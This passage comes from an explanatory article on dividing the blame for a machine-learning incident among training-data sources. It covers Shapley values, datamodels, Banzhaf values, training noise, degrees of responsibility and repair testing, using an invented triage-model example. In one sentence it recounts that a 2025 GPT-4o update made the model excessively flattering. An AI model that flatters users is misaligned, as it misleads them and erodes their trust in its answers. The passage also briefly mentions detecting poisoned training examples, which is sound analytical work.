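| TNDM-CP | 0.148 | 0.087 | 1.939 |
| TNDM-TT | 0.188 | 0.071 | 1.395 |

After 1,024 runs, TNDM-TT had an 89 per cent lower prediction error than the linear datamodel. Doubling the number of runs barely reduced the linear datamodel's error, because more data can't correct a formula that has the wrong form. The last column shows how well each datamodel predicted the effect of removing every group that taught one relation. This test is the closest to an investigator's problem and is like cleaning both A and B.

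Heidari and colleagues designed this task to contain strong interactions, so 89 per cent is probably near the best the method can do. In a more ordinary test, they fine-tuned Qwen2-7B, an open language model, on different selections of facts about sport and music. The linear datamodel explained 0.579 of the variation in results on new selections (R²), a single TNDM-CP fit explained 0.668, and a combination of several fits explained 0.734. The single fit's R² had a standard deviation of 0.084 across 15 ways of splitting the data, about as large as its improvement over the linear datamodel. Including interaction terms for all pairs did slightly worse than the linear datamodel, so extra terms can reduce accuracy when there are few runs to fit them.

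Once fitted, the datamodel can supply Shapley shares, interaction indices and predicted removal effects without further training. Heidari and colleagues tested this on a task with eight groups, where they could get exact answers by training on all 256 coalitions. TNDM-CP needed 64 of those coalitions to estimate the shares and interactions more accurately than the other datamodels they compared. Results were weaker on a set of news articles, where the typical error in the Shapley shares with 128 training runs was 33 per cent for TNDM-TT and 36 per cent for the linear datamodel. Simpler nonlinear methods did better over the whole range of training budgets.

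A fitted datamodel is a surrogate, so shares calculated from it add up to the error it predicts, which may differ from the error the investigator measured. Before relying on a predicted interaction, the investigator should retrain the model with the sources involved removed separately and then together. This takes three training runs for one pair.

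## Sampling error and training noise

Calculating the shares of 35, 35, 20 and 0 requires knowing the exact error of all sixteen coalitions. With many players, an investigator can evaluate only some of the coalitions, which introduces sampling error into the shares. Evaluating more coalitions reduces this error. Training noise, the variation between training runs on the same coalition, affects the shares even when the investigator has trained a model on every coalition.

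### Sampling joining orders

Permutation sampling estimates the shares from a random sample of joining orders. For each order, the investigator starts with no players, adds them one at a time, and measures the error after each addition. The change in error when a player joins is that player's contribution in that order. The player's estimated share is the average of its contributions across the sampled orders.

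Suppose the first order is A, B, C, D. A adds 60 misses, B adds none, C adds 30 and D adds none. The contributions sum to 90 because each step starts where the previous one ended, so efficiency holds exactly in every order and in the average. The null-player axiom also holds exactly, since D adds nothing in any order. Symmetry holds only on average, since A and B have the same effect on every coalition but this order gives A 60 misses and B none. Additivity holds exactly if the investigator uses the same orders for both types of error, such as misses and false alarms.

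In *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, Goldwasser and Hooker (2024) describe a version that samples different coalitions for each player. Because the contributions no longer come from the same orders, efficiency also holds only on average.

Over the six orders of A, B and C, source A adds 60, 60, 0, 0, 90 and 0 misses, with a mean of 35 and a standard deviation of 36.4. The average over sampled orders is unbiased and follows a bell curve when the sample is large, as Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, explain. To estimate A's share to within 2 misses with 95 per cent confidence, the investigator therefore needs about

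$$\left(\frac{1.96\times 36.4}{2}\right)^2\approx 1{,}270$$

sampled orders. The standard deviation is large because the sources interact. A adds 90 misses when it joins after C but before B, and nothing when B is already there. If A always added 35, a single order would give its exact share. C always adds either 0 or 30, so its standard deviation is only 14.1 and about 190 orders are enough.

With four sources, sampling is unnecessary because evaluating all sixteen coalitions gives the exact answer. With n players, each sampled order requires n − 1 evaluations, plus the empty and full coalitions, which are evaluated only once. At A's standard deviation, sampling 1,270 orders of 14 players takes about 16,500 evaluations, roughly as many as evaluating all 16,384 coalitions. With 20 players, the same number of orders takes about 24,000 evaluations, while evaluating every coalition takes more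 than a million.

A margin of 2 misses may also be too wide when there are many sources, because each source's share is smaller. Tamine and colleagues point out that an estimator's relative error disappears only if its absolute error shrinks faster than the shares do. An investigator with a hundred sources should therefore set the margin relative to the shares.

### Pairing each order with its reverse

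Pairing each sampled order with its reverse is a simple way to reduce sampling error. A player that joins early in one order joins late in the other, so the average covers both small and large coalitions. In the incident, the order A, B, C, D and its reverse give average contributions of 30 for A, 45 for B, 15 for C and 0 for D. A's average is 30 in two-thirds of the possible pairs and 45 in the rest. The standard deviation of this average falls to 7.1, so about 48 pairs, or 96 orders, are enough for the same margin of 2 misses.

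Mayer and Wüthrich prove that a single pair gives the exact shares if no interaction involves more than two players. In the incident, different pairs give different results because A, B and C have a joint effect of −30. This disagreement is useful because it shows that a report limited to pairwise interactions would leave something out. Even when some players have more complicated interactions, one pair still gives exact shares for a separate group whose interactions are at most pairwise.

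*Efficient Shapley Performance Attribution for Least-Squares Regression* (2023) reports that pairing often makes the estimates converge more than twice as fast, but helps little when the input features are nearly combinations of one another. *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* (2021) instead proposes choosing each new order to differ from those already sampled. Under certain conditions, halving the error then takes twice as many orders instead of four times as many.

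### Estimating shares by regression

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced along with SHAP, applies the weighted least-squares fit described earlier to a sample of coalitions. It requires the scores to add up to the measured total, so efficiency holds exactly for any sample.

Regression on a sample of coalitions can violate the null-player axiom, which gives a score of zero to any source that never changes the error. Suppose the investigator has evaluated A, B and C alone, and the three coalitions that leave out only A, only B or only C. The best-fitting scores that add up to 90 are 30 each for A and B, and 15 each for C and D. D gets 15 misses although it never changes the error. Adding the sources in one order and then in reverse also takes six evaluations here, but gives D exactly zero. An investigator who uses regression should therefore check a source's marginal contributions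 before blaming it on the basis of a small positive share.

Regression can still be more accurate overall. In an example with ten players, Mayer and Wüthrich found that KernelSHAP with paired coalitions used evaluations more efficiently than paired orders did. *Improving KernelSHAP* (Covert and Lee, 2020) introduced this pairing, which matches each coalition with the players it leaves out. Across four datasets, pairing cut the samples needed by a factor of nine on average. The paper also presents a provably unbiased version of KernelSHAP, but without pairing it needed between 24 and 1,269 times as many samples as the original, whose bias was negligible.

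Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, explain why pairing works. Any game can be split into two parts:

$$v_{\text{odd}}(S)=\frac{v(S)-v(N\setminus S)}{2},\qquad v_{\text{even}}(S)=\frac{v(S)+v(N\setminus S)}{2}$$

The Shapley shares depend only on the odd part. For example, if A and B together caused 10 more misses, and C and D together did too, none of the four shares would change. Pairing separates the odd part from the even part, so the even part no longer affects the estimate.

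Their method, OddSHAP, uses decision trees to find the most important interactions in the odd part and includes them in the regression. They tested it on eight games that divide a model's prediction among 14 to 101 features. With about 100 evaluations per feature, its mean squared error was between 9 and roughly 10,000 times lower than that of permutation sampling. With 10,000 evaluations, it was 6 to 62 times lower than that of LeverageSHAP, a 2025 improvement on KernelSHAP that includes no interactions. (A 62-fold reduction in squared error makes the typical error about eight times smaller.)

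A 2025 method did slightly better on the two neural networks in these tests. It fits decision trees to the sampled coalitions, calculates shares from the trees, and corrects those shares using the gaps between predicted and measured values. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) tested this method with random noise added to the game. The method's estimates were the most accurate, often by several orders of magnitude, especially when the noise was small.

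These gains are most useful for input features, because with twenty data sources, 100 evaluations per player would require 2,000 training runs. The eight games Fumagalli and colleagues used have no training noise, so their results cover only sampling error.

### When the same coalition gives different results

Suppose the investigator trains one model on each of the sixteen coalitions, and the number of misses varies between runs on the same coalition with a standard deviation of 6. There is no sampling error, but every measurement contains noise.

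A's share is a weighted sum of all sixteen measurements. The weight is 1/4 for four of them (no sources, A alone, all sources, and all except A) and 1/12 for the other twelve, with a minus sign wherever A is absent. If the runs are independent, the variance of A's share is

$$36\left[4\left(\tfrac14\right)^2+12\left(\tfrac1{12}\right)^2\right]=12$$

The standard error of each source's share, which is the typical distance between the estimate and the true share, is therefore 6/√3, or about 3.5 misses. D's measured share will usually be a few misses above or below zero, and A and B will almost certainly get different shares. The shares still add up exactly to the measured total, but the total is the difference between two noisy measurements and has a standard error of 8.5 misses.

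Training twelve models on each coalition takes 192 runs and reduces the standard error of each share to 1.0. Covert and Lee point out that, because the Shapley value is linear, the investigator gets the same result by averaging the runs first or by calculating the shares from each set of runs and averaging those. Calculating the shares separately is better because it gives twelve estimates for each source, and their spread shows how precise the average is.

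Jia and Pei (2026), in *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data*, apply the same approach to a different source of randomness. In their setting, hospitals release a fresh random sample of their records for each round of training, so every round is a new game. They calculate shares in each game and estimate the variance from the differences between games. If they sample only a few joining orders within each game, these differences also include sampling error. In their example with two games and two orders in each, one player gets 4.5 in the first game and 2.5 in the second. Some of that gap may come from the choice of orders rather than the data.

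Sampling error and training noise can differ greatly in size. If the investigator of the triage model sampled orders and trained new models for each one, the variance in A's contribution would be 1,325 from interaction and only 72 from training noise. A margin of error of 2 misses would take about 1,340 orders, or 6,700 training runs, compared with 192 runs for evaluating every coalition. With few sources, it therefore makes sense to evaluate every coalition before repeating any.

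Reusing models can make the result look more precise than it is. Suppose the investigator trains one model per coalition, stores the results and uses them to evaluate a million sampled orders. The margin of error calculated from the spread between orders is then close to zero, but the shares still have a standard error of 3.5 because all the orders use the same sixteen noisy measurements.

Averaging over more training runs reduces the effect of training noise, which scatters the shares around their true values. But noise in the test cases pushed the shares towards zero in experiments by Shen and colleagues, and more training runs would not correct that shift.

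Training noise doesn't affect an investigator who divides one deployed model's error among its input features, because the model stays the same. In-Run Data Shapley likewise describes a single training run. But training noise matters if the investigator makes a claim about the developer's training procedure. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) trained 50 models on the same data with different random seeds and compared their SHAP rankings on a fixed test set. The order was unstable for 23 per cent of feature pairs, and for 37 per cent when the test set also varied.

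| Axiom | Sampled orders, no training noise | KernelSHAP on sampled coalitions, no training noise | All coalitions, with training noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Exact | Exact | Exact for the measured total, which contains noise |
| Null player | Exact | Approximate | Only on average |
| Symmetry | Only on average | Approximate | Only on average |
| Additivity | Exact if both errors use the same orders | Exact if both errors use the same coalitions | Exact if both errors come from the same trained models |

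KernelSHAP's entries become exact when it includes every coalition with the correct weights. Methods that choose different interactions for each game, such as OddSHAP, may not satisfy additivity even when they use the same coalitions.

### Data Banzhaf

Training noise is a much bigger problem when the players are single training examples, because each one changes the error so little. Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, calculated Shapley shares for CIFAR-10 images five times, changing only the random seed used in training. The average rank correlation between the results was about 0.04, so the rankings were almost unrelated. For removal effects, it was about 0.001. Among 20 images, five of them mislabelled, the shares of the mislabelled images overlapped heavily with those of the others.

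They propose using the Banzhaf value instead. In the same experiment, its average rank correlation between runs was 0.86. The Shapley value is more sensitive to noise because it gives each coalition size the same total weight. Only one coalition has no other players, and only one has all of them, so noise in a handful of runs can have a large effect. The Banzhaf value spreads the weight, and therefore the noise, evenly over all coalitions.

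The Banzhaf value is easy to estimate. The investigator trains models on random coalitions, including each player with probability 1/2. A's score is the average error of the models trained with A minus the average error of those trained without it. In the incident, models with A average 75 misses and models without A average 37.5, so A's score is 37.5. Every run helps to estimate every player's score, unlike in permutation sampling.

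Wang and Jia measure robustness with a safety margin. This is the smallest amount of noise that could reverse the order of two players when one adds more error than the other, by at least τ on average, at every coalition size. The amount is the square root of the summed squared noise over all coalitions. The removal effect has a margin of τ. With n players, the Banzhaf value has a margin of 2^(n/2 − 1) τ, the largest of any semivalue. With four players, the margin is 2τ for the Banzhaf value and 1.9τ for the Shapley value. With twenty, the margins are 512τ and about 13τ.

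The theoretical advantage is tiny for four sources. The guarantee also doesn't cover A and C in the incident, because A adds more misses than C in small coalitions but fewer when B is present.

A stable ranking can still be wrong. Wang and Jia flipped 10 per cent of the labels in thirteen datasets and tried to find the flipped labels from the scores. The Banzhaf value did better than the Shapley value on eight datasets, equally well on one and worse on four. On a fraud dataset, the F1 scores were 0.47 for the Banzhaf value and 0.65 for the Shapley value.

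### Other semivalues

Semivalues satisfy symmetry, the null-player axiom and linearity, but only the Shapley value also satisfies efficiency. Li and Yu, in *Robust Data Valuation with Weighted Banzhaf Values*, study semivalues that include each other player with probability w. Setting w to 1/2 gives the Banzhaf value, and setting it to 1 gives the removal effect. Averaging over w from 0 to 1 gives the Shapley value.

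Li and Yu found that the plain Banzhaf value is not always the most stable. Under their model of noise, the best w shifts weight towards whichever coalitions, small or large, give less noisy results. No single rule was best in all their experiments.

Choosing w to reduce noise also changes what the scores measure. In the incident, the scores are

$$\phi_A(w)=(1-w)(60+30w),\qquad \phi_C(w)=30\bigl[1-(1-w)^2\bigr]$$

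A scores higher than C when w is below 2/3 and lower when w is above it. An analyst who picked w = 0.8 for stability would report 16.8 misses for A and 28.8 for C. Both scores are correct averages, but they give much more weight to coalitions in which B is present and A adds nothing.

*Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses another semivalue, the average marginal effect. For each training run, the researchers pick a probability of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8 and include each data point or source with that probability. They estimate all the effects together with LASSO, a regression that sets small effects to zero. When only k of N data points or sources have an effect, the number of training runs needed grows in proportion to k log N. The method therefore suits a search for a few poisoned examples in a large dataset. They also offer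 a version that controls the rate of false accusations.

One of their experiments also shows why removal effects can fail. They trained models on random subsets of a poisoned image dataset. Dropping up to half of the data had no effect on the wrong answer, so the removal effect of any single example was close to zero. The poisoned examples made a difference only when the training set was much smaller.

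The following table applies these rules to the incident. The last column gives the standard error from training noise with one run per coalition.

| Rule | A | B | C | D | Total | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 35 | 35 | 20 | 0 | 90 | 3.5 |
| Average marginal effect | 36 | 36 | 21 | 0 | 93 | 3.2 |
| Banzhaf value | 37.5 | 37.5 | 22.5 | 0 | 97.5 | 3.0 |
| Removal effect | 0 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 8.5 |

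### Is stability worth giving up efficiency?

Wang and Jia cite Kwon and Zou's argument that efficiency is not essential in machine learning. A model's accuracy usually doesn't have to be divided up like money, and many applications need only a ranking, which stays the same if all the scores are multiplied by the same positive number. This argument is convincing for someone deciding which of 50,000 records to inspect first. If the ranking were unstable, that person would inspect different records after each run.

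The Banzhaf value is less convincing when a loss must be fully allocated. A supplier could reasonably refuse to pay for the 7.5 misses by which the Banzhaf scores exceed the actual total. The investigator could rescale the scores to 34.6, 34.6 and 20.8, which add up to 90, but rescaling breaks additivity. If the investigator instead divided the 60 misses from wrong labels and the 30 from amplification separately, rescaled each set of scores to the right total and added them up, the result would be 36 each for A and B and 18 for C. The two results for C differ by almost 3 misses, and the Banzhaf value doesn't determine which calculation to use.

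With few sources, the investigator can make Shapley shares as stable as Banzhaf scores by training more models. Sixteen runs of each coalition make the Shapley shares as precise as twelve runs make the Banzhaf scores. The extra 64 training runs may be expensive, but they preserve the axiom that the shares add up to the loss. With many records, a reasonable compromise is to find suspicious records with a stable semivalue, then calculate Shapley shares for the few sources they came from.

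### Intervals and rankings

An investigator should report an interval with every share and state which errors it covers. With twelve runs of all sixteen coalitions, the 95 per cent margin is about 2 misses for each source. The report should also give the number of coalitions, runs and sampled orders so that readers can check the margin. For input features, sampling the reference records adds another error. *The Explanation Game* (2019) shows how to calculate one interval that covers both this error and the error from sampling coalitions.

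If D's measured share is 1.3 with a margin of 2, the investigator can conclude that D's average contribution is small, but not that D is a null player. To clear D, the investigator should also report how much adding D changed each coalition's error, with an interval for each change.

The ranking of the shares needs a separate test. A and B have equal true shares, so their measured order is due to chance, and more runs will not settle it. C's share is 15 misses lower than either. With one run per coalition, the difference between two shares has a standard error of about 4.5, so it is already fairly safe to conclude that C's share is smaller than A's or B's.

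Goldwasser and Hooker provide tests for both kinds of claim. To check an order, they test whether the highest share exceeds all the others, then whether the second highest exceeds those below it, and so on, stopping at the first failure. The test accounts for the analyst having picked the leader after seeing the results. In the incident, it would normally stop at the first step, because A and B are tied. Their other test checks whether the top few players are the right ones, regardless of order. Both tests assume independent estimates, which isn't quite true when the shares come from the same training runs, but in their experiments the tests remained valid and were somewhat conservative.

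An investigator should not keep adding runs until the ranking becomes statistically significant. Each check for significance is another chance of a false positive, so the usual error rate no longer applies. Goldwasser and Hooker use a sequential test that remains valid when the analyst stops early. Covert and Lee suggest stopping when the largest standard error falls below a fixed fraction, such as 1 per cent, of the gap between the highest and lowest shares. It is simpler to fix the number of runs in the written plan, along with the game.

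None of these intervals covers the choice of game, so the investigator should report the range of shares across the alternative games separately.

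## From shares to a finding that can be defended

People who commission an investigation usually want to know four things: what contributed to the harm, what would have prevented it, what to repair, and who is answerable. Shapley shares address only the first. In the invented incident, A and B each account for 35 of the 90 excess misses, C for 20 and D for none. Removal effects address the second: removing C alone would have prevented 30 misses, and removing A and B together would have prevented all 90. To choose a repair, the developer also needs to know its cost and side effects. Deciding who is answerable requires evidence about duties and conduct, which the coalition table does not contain.

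### Degrees of responsibility

Computer scientists who study causation grade causes differently. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern give each cause a degree of responsibility of 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause.

Suppose a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0. A single vote would be decisive only if five other voters had switched sides, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, every winning vote is decisive, so each winning voter's degree is 1. The degrees add up to 11/6 in the first election and 6 in the second. They need not add up to 1, because each measures how close a vote came to being decisive, not its portion of the victory. Shapley shares must add up to 1, so each winning voter's share is 1/11 in the first election and 1/6 in the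 second.

Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, use a later version of this idea to investigate harm caused by teams of AI agents. They look for minimal causes, which are sets of players whose removal would have prevented the outcome and which have no unnecessary members. Each minimal cause X has the grade

$$\rho=\frac{1}{|X|+|W|}$$

where W contains any other facts that the analyst has to hold at their actual values for the test to work. A player gets the highest grade of any minimal cause it belongs to. If adding a player never prevents the harm, as in the invented incident, W is empty and the grade is 1 divided by the size of the set.

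Degrees require a yes-or-no outcome, such as "more than 60 excess misses". Removing C leaves 60 excess misses, so C is a minimal cause by itself and has a degree of 1. Removing only A or only B changes nothing, but removing both leaves no excess misses, so together they form the other minimal cause and each has a degree of 1/2.

| Source | Degree for "more than 60 misses" | Shapley share of the same event | Degree for "any excess misses" |
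|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| B | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| C | 1 | 2/3 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Degrees are more useful for prevention. A degree of 1/2 means that the developer would have had to clean one other source along with this one, so the minimal causes themselves are worth reporting. Extra copies of the mislabelled batch don't affect C's degree. With four copies, C still has a degree of 1 and each copy has 1/4, whereas C's Shapley share of the event rises to 4/5.

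Shapley shares are better for dividing a loss, because they add up to it and can reflect its size. With degrees, 61 misses and 90 misses count as the same event, and C's degree drops from 1 to 0 when the event is redefined as "any excess misses". *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) cautions that the number itself may have no meaning beyond ranking causes.

Players can also have equal degrees but different shares. Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, describe an outcome that nobody could have prevented alone, but that players 1 and 3, or players 2 and 3, could have prevented together. All three players have a degree of 1/2, although no group could have prevented the outcome without player 3. The Shapley value gives player 3 a share of 2/3 and the others 1/6 each.

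The two approaches can also disagree when one cause takes effect before another can. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock breaks it just before Billy's arrives. Chockler and Halpern give Billy a degree of responsibility of 0 because his rock never hit the bottle. A Shapley calculation based only on who threw gives each of them 1/2. Baier and colleagues also hold both equally responsible, and compare them to two assassins who shoot at the same moment. In the invented incident, the vendor might argue that the model had already learned the wrong labels from A before it reached B. Retraining on coalitions cannot settle that argument, because it is about what happened during one particular training run.

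### Audita's experiments

Du and Chen compared their method with Shapley shares and several others. In one experiment, maths problems were solved by a team of AI agents made up of a planner, three solvers, an aggregator that combined the solvers' answers, and a verifier. Du and Chen introduced faults into three sets of 480 cases. Of the 145 cases that went wrong, 138 had joint causes: a solver made a mistake, and the aggregator failed to produce the right combined answer.

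They also simulated robot accidents based on 42 public accident records. These included harms with two sufficient causes, commands that had no effect, and warnings that nobody sent. The table shows how far each method's results were from the correct degrees of responsibility.

| Method | Error on maths problems | Average error on simulated accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Language model as judge | 0.589 | 0.303 |
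| Changing one step at a time | 0.408 | 0.433 |
| Shapley shares | 0.223 | 0.452 |
| Audita without duties | 0.408 | 0.367 |
| Audita | 0.170 | 0.000 |

On the maths problems, a version of Audita that was never given the correct answers did slightly better, with an error of 0.159. In 300 simulated accidents where nobody was at fault, Audita assigned no blame, while the language models assigned blame every time.

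These results do not show that degrees are better than shares in general. The correct answers were themselves degrees of responsibility that took duties into account, so an exact Shapley share could count as an error. Most of Audita's advantage on the maths problems came from information about each agent's duties, since without it Audita did worse than Shapley shares. An investigator could add the same information to Shapley shares in a second step, as the court did in *Webb*, but Du and Chen did not test this. Audita also did worse with the weakest of the three language models, with an error of 0.111 compared with 0.041 for Shapley shares.

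Findings of fault also depended heavily on the choice of duties. When Du and Chen kept the causal facts the same and changed only the duties, the finding changed in 69.8 per cent of cases.

Audita's replay test is useful however an investigator grades the causes. Before reporting a cause, Audita replays the incident without it and checks that the risk of harm falls by at least a set margin. An exact replay requires the original model weights, fixed random seeds and software that gives the same output each time. Even running several replays at once can change the results. If the model runs on another company's servers, Audita repeats the replay many times and reports a confidence interval, along with a score for how closely the replayed actions match the recorded ones.

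The statistical version needs many replays. With 100 replays of each version and a 5 per cent error rate, the measured risk has to fall by about 30 percentage points more than the margin. With 1,000 replays, it has to fall by about 9 points more. The test also assumes that the agents influence one another only through recorded messages. The search for causes slows as the number of candidates grows, from about a second with eight to about a minute with fourteen.

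### Testing the repair

For training data, retraining the model without the suspected set of faults is the equivalent of a replay. In the invented incident, this means correcting the labels in both A and B. The coalition table already gives the predicted result, but a separate test is still worthwhile because the developer's actual repair may differ from the clean data used in the calculation.

The investigator should compare the repaired models with new models trained on the original, faulty data. The deployed model's 97 excess misses were 7 above the average for its training procedure, so retraining without any repair would appear to prevent 7 misses. With twelve runs of each version and the standard deviation of 6 misses assumed earlier, the difference between the two averages has a margin of error of about 5 misses, so the test would easily detect a fall of 90 but could overlook a fall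 of 4.

The investigator should score both groups of models on all severe cases from the incident period, not only those the deployed model missed, because any new model will catch some of the missed cases by chance. They should also test both groups on cases that nobody used to choose the suspects, and check for other errors, such as false alarms. Correcting a random batch of the same size as the suspect batch is another useful check. Du and Chen made a similar comparison in their simulation, where a single repair guided by Audita prevented 2.4 times as much physical harm as a random one.

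Shapley values divide an error only among the causes included as players, so rival explanations involving other causes need separate tests. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) suggest looking for causes in the system's design and training, the circumstances of its use, and the agent's own mistakes in understanding or acting. They link each possible cause to the records that could confirm it.

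There are several rival explanations for the triage model's misses. If the hospital began admitting different patients, the model should still do as well as before on each kind of patient. If staff overrode correct rankings, the overrides should appear in the logs. If a device sent readings in the wrong units, correcting them and rerunning the deployed model should remove the misses.

Testing possible causes one at a time can miss a joint effect. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues recount that OpenAI thought the problem might have come from a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial individually. An investigator who tested each change alone could have ruled out all of them.

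### From data sources to people

The shares so far belong to data sources, and dividing responsibility among people requires a different game, in which the players are decisions. In the invented incident, the vendor copied the contractor's labels along with the records. Source B would therefore have been correct if the contractor had labelled the records correctly, while source A would have caused the same misses even if the vendor had never sold its copy. This makes the vendor's decision a null player. The contractor's labelling gets 75 misses, the resampling list gets 15 and the vendor gets none, although source B had a share of 35.

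Now suppose the developer could have caught the wrong labels in both batches by checking them. If the failure to check is also a player, the 60 misses from wrong labels required two decisions and the other 30 required three. The contractor and the developer then get 40 misses each, and the resampling list gets 10. The failure should count as a player only if the developer had a duty to check. Audita likewise counts a missing action as a possible cause only if somebody had a duty to take it.

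Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame also depends on what a person believed. They describe a firing squad of ten in which only one marksman has live bullets, and nobody knows which one. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death, and the others have 0. If each of them believes that all ten are equally likely to have the live bullets, each has a degree of blame of 1/10. A court may care more about what someone should have known. For example, a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing its documented side effects may deserve blame for not checking.

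Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, combine this approach with the Shapley value. They define each group's blameworthiness by how much the group could have reduced the risk and at what cost, then use the Shapley value to divide the blame among its members. In their example, a committee of seven fails to pass a bill that everyone agrees should pass. Two members have identical beliefs, except that changing her own vote would have cost one 2,000 units and the other 500. The first has a blameworthiness of 0.073 and the second 0.120. By the same reasoning, a vendor that could have checked its labels cheaply would be more blameworthy, provided the check could have made a difference.

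Some philosophers object to any division of responsibility. David Cooper compares collective responsibility to a stew, whose flavour comes from the combination of ingredients and not from a measurable amount of each. Friedenberg and Halpern, who discuss this comparison, think he would reject efficiency in such cases.

The law sometimes postpones dividing the loss. Under joint and several liability, the victim can recover all of it from any one of the liable parties, who can then try to recover part of it from the others. A list of minimal causes may help with the victim's claim, but the claims between the parties require amounts that add up to the loss.

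### Learning without blame

Many accident investigators prefer not to divide blame at all. Hospitals have long held morbidity and mortality conferences, where doctors review bad outcomes to learn from them. In *AI Morbidity and Mortality*, Mui, Sittig and colleagues (2026) propose similar reviews for failures of clinical AI, including triage models. The reviews would be "blame-free but not accountability-free", and each would end with a corrective action, a person responsible for it, a deadline and a plan for follow-up.

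The method does not treat blame as a choice between the AI and the clinician, because harm often comes from how the model, its users and the hospital's procedures interact. Missing logs count as a limitation of the review and may themselves need corrective action. Evidence for the method is still limited. Two reviewers agreed on every classification of five illustrative cases, but their initials suggest that both helped write the paper.

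Shapley shares can hinder this kind of learning. A supplier that expects to be billed according to its share has a reason to withhold records or argue about how to define the players. Ranking sources by share can also lead the developer to repair the wrong one first.

Insurers and courts have to decide who pays for a loss. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that insurers encourage or require structured forensic reports before settling major claims. It also suggests that policies exclude some losses caused by failures at the company that supplied the underlying AI model. Under such a policy, the cause of a loss may determine whether the insurer pays. If the supplier's model and the customer's own data together caused the loss, someone has to decide how the exclusion applies.

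The same experiments can serve both purposes. A review for learning needs the joint effects and the tested repair, but not the shares. If a court or insurer later needs the shares, an investigator can calculate them from the same coalition table and add evidence about duties. Du and Chen similarly describe Audita's verdict as an input to legal judgment, not a division of legal liability. Trout and colleagues recommend that governments clarify liability and make voluntary reporting easier. This seems sensible, because uncertainty about liability probably also discourages reporting.

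### A reporting checklist

Sarpong and Commey propose ten items that anyone who publishes feature attributions should report. Their list is not an agreed standard and does not cover attribution to training data. Most of the items also apply to an incident investigation, but the investigation has to add to them.

| Item in Sarpong and Commey's checklist | What an incident investigation should add |
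|---|---|
| Model and the output to explain | Evidence that this version caused the incident, the error measure, and how the investigator chose the cases |
| Features and their grouping | The data sources or decisions that serve as players, and any copies among them |
| Reference values | What replaces an absent source |
| Value function | The measured error of every coalition |
| Coalition or sampling strategy | The number of training runs for each coalition |
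| Axioms satisfied and not satisfied | The total that the shares add up to |
| Approximation, random seeds and uncertainty | Training noise as well as sampling error |
| Sanity checks | A repeat with clean data in place of the faulty batches |
| Faithfulness and stability | The result of retraining after the repair |
| Known failure modes | Results under other reasonable games, and tests of rival explanations |

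The usual sanity check is to randomise the model's parameters or training labels and see whether the attributions change. For data sources, the investigator can replace A, B and C with clean batches and repeat the calculation. The shares should then be close to zero.

Sarpong and Commey also warn against reading attributions as causal effects, for example by saying that a feature caused a prediction. Retraining experiments give firmer support for causal claims because the investigator changes the data. The report should still give removal effects separately from the shares, keep any judgment about fault in its own section, and include the plan that the investigator wrote before seeing the results.

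### A model finding

The finding below is for the invented incident. The repair test results are also invented, and for simplicity, the measured shares equal the true ones.

> The deployed triage model missed 97 more severe cases per 1,000 than models trained on clean data. Models trained by the same procedure had 90 excess misses on average, with a 95 per cent margin of 5, and the other seven are within the normal variation between training runs. To divide the 90 misses among data sources A, B, C and D, the investigator treated the sources as players, replaced absent sources with clean versions, and trained twelve models on each of the sixteen combinations, whose errors are in the appendix. The investigator fixed this method and two alternatives in writing before seeing any results. The Shapley shares are 35 misses each for A and B, 20 for C and 0 for D, each with a margin of 2. Under the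 two alternatives, A and B together had 75 or 50 misses, C had 15 or 30, and D had 0 or 10. The shares do not establish who was at fault or predict the effect of removing a single source. A and B contain the same wrong labels, so correcting only one of them would not have prevented any misses. C added 30 misses, but only when A or B was also present, so replacing C alone would have left 60. The investigator then corrected the labels in both A and B and trained twelve new models, which had 1 excess miss on cases from the incident period and 2 on cases from the following month, each with a margin of 5. Twelve new models trained on the original labels had 91 and 88. The rate of false alarms did not change measurably. The deployed model did equally badly on patients admitted before and after the hospital's recent expansion, so a change in patients does not explain the misses, and the logs show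 that staff followed the model's rankings.

A news report or executive summary with room for only one sentence should give the result of the repair: correcting the labels in both A and B removed almost all of the excess misses, and correcting either batch alone would have removed none.
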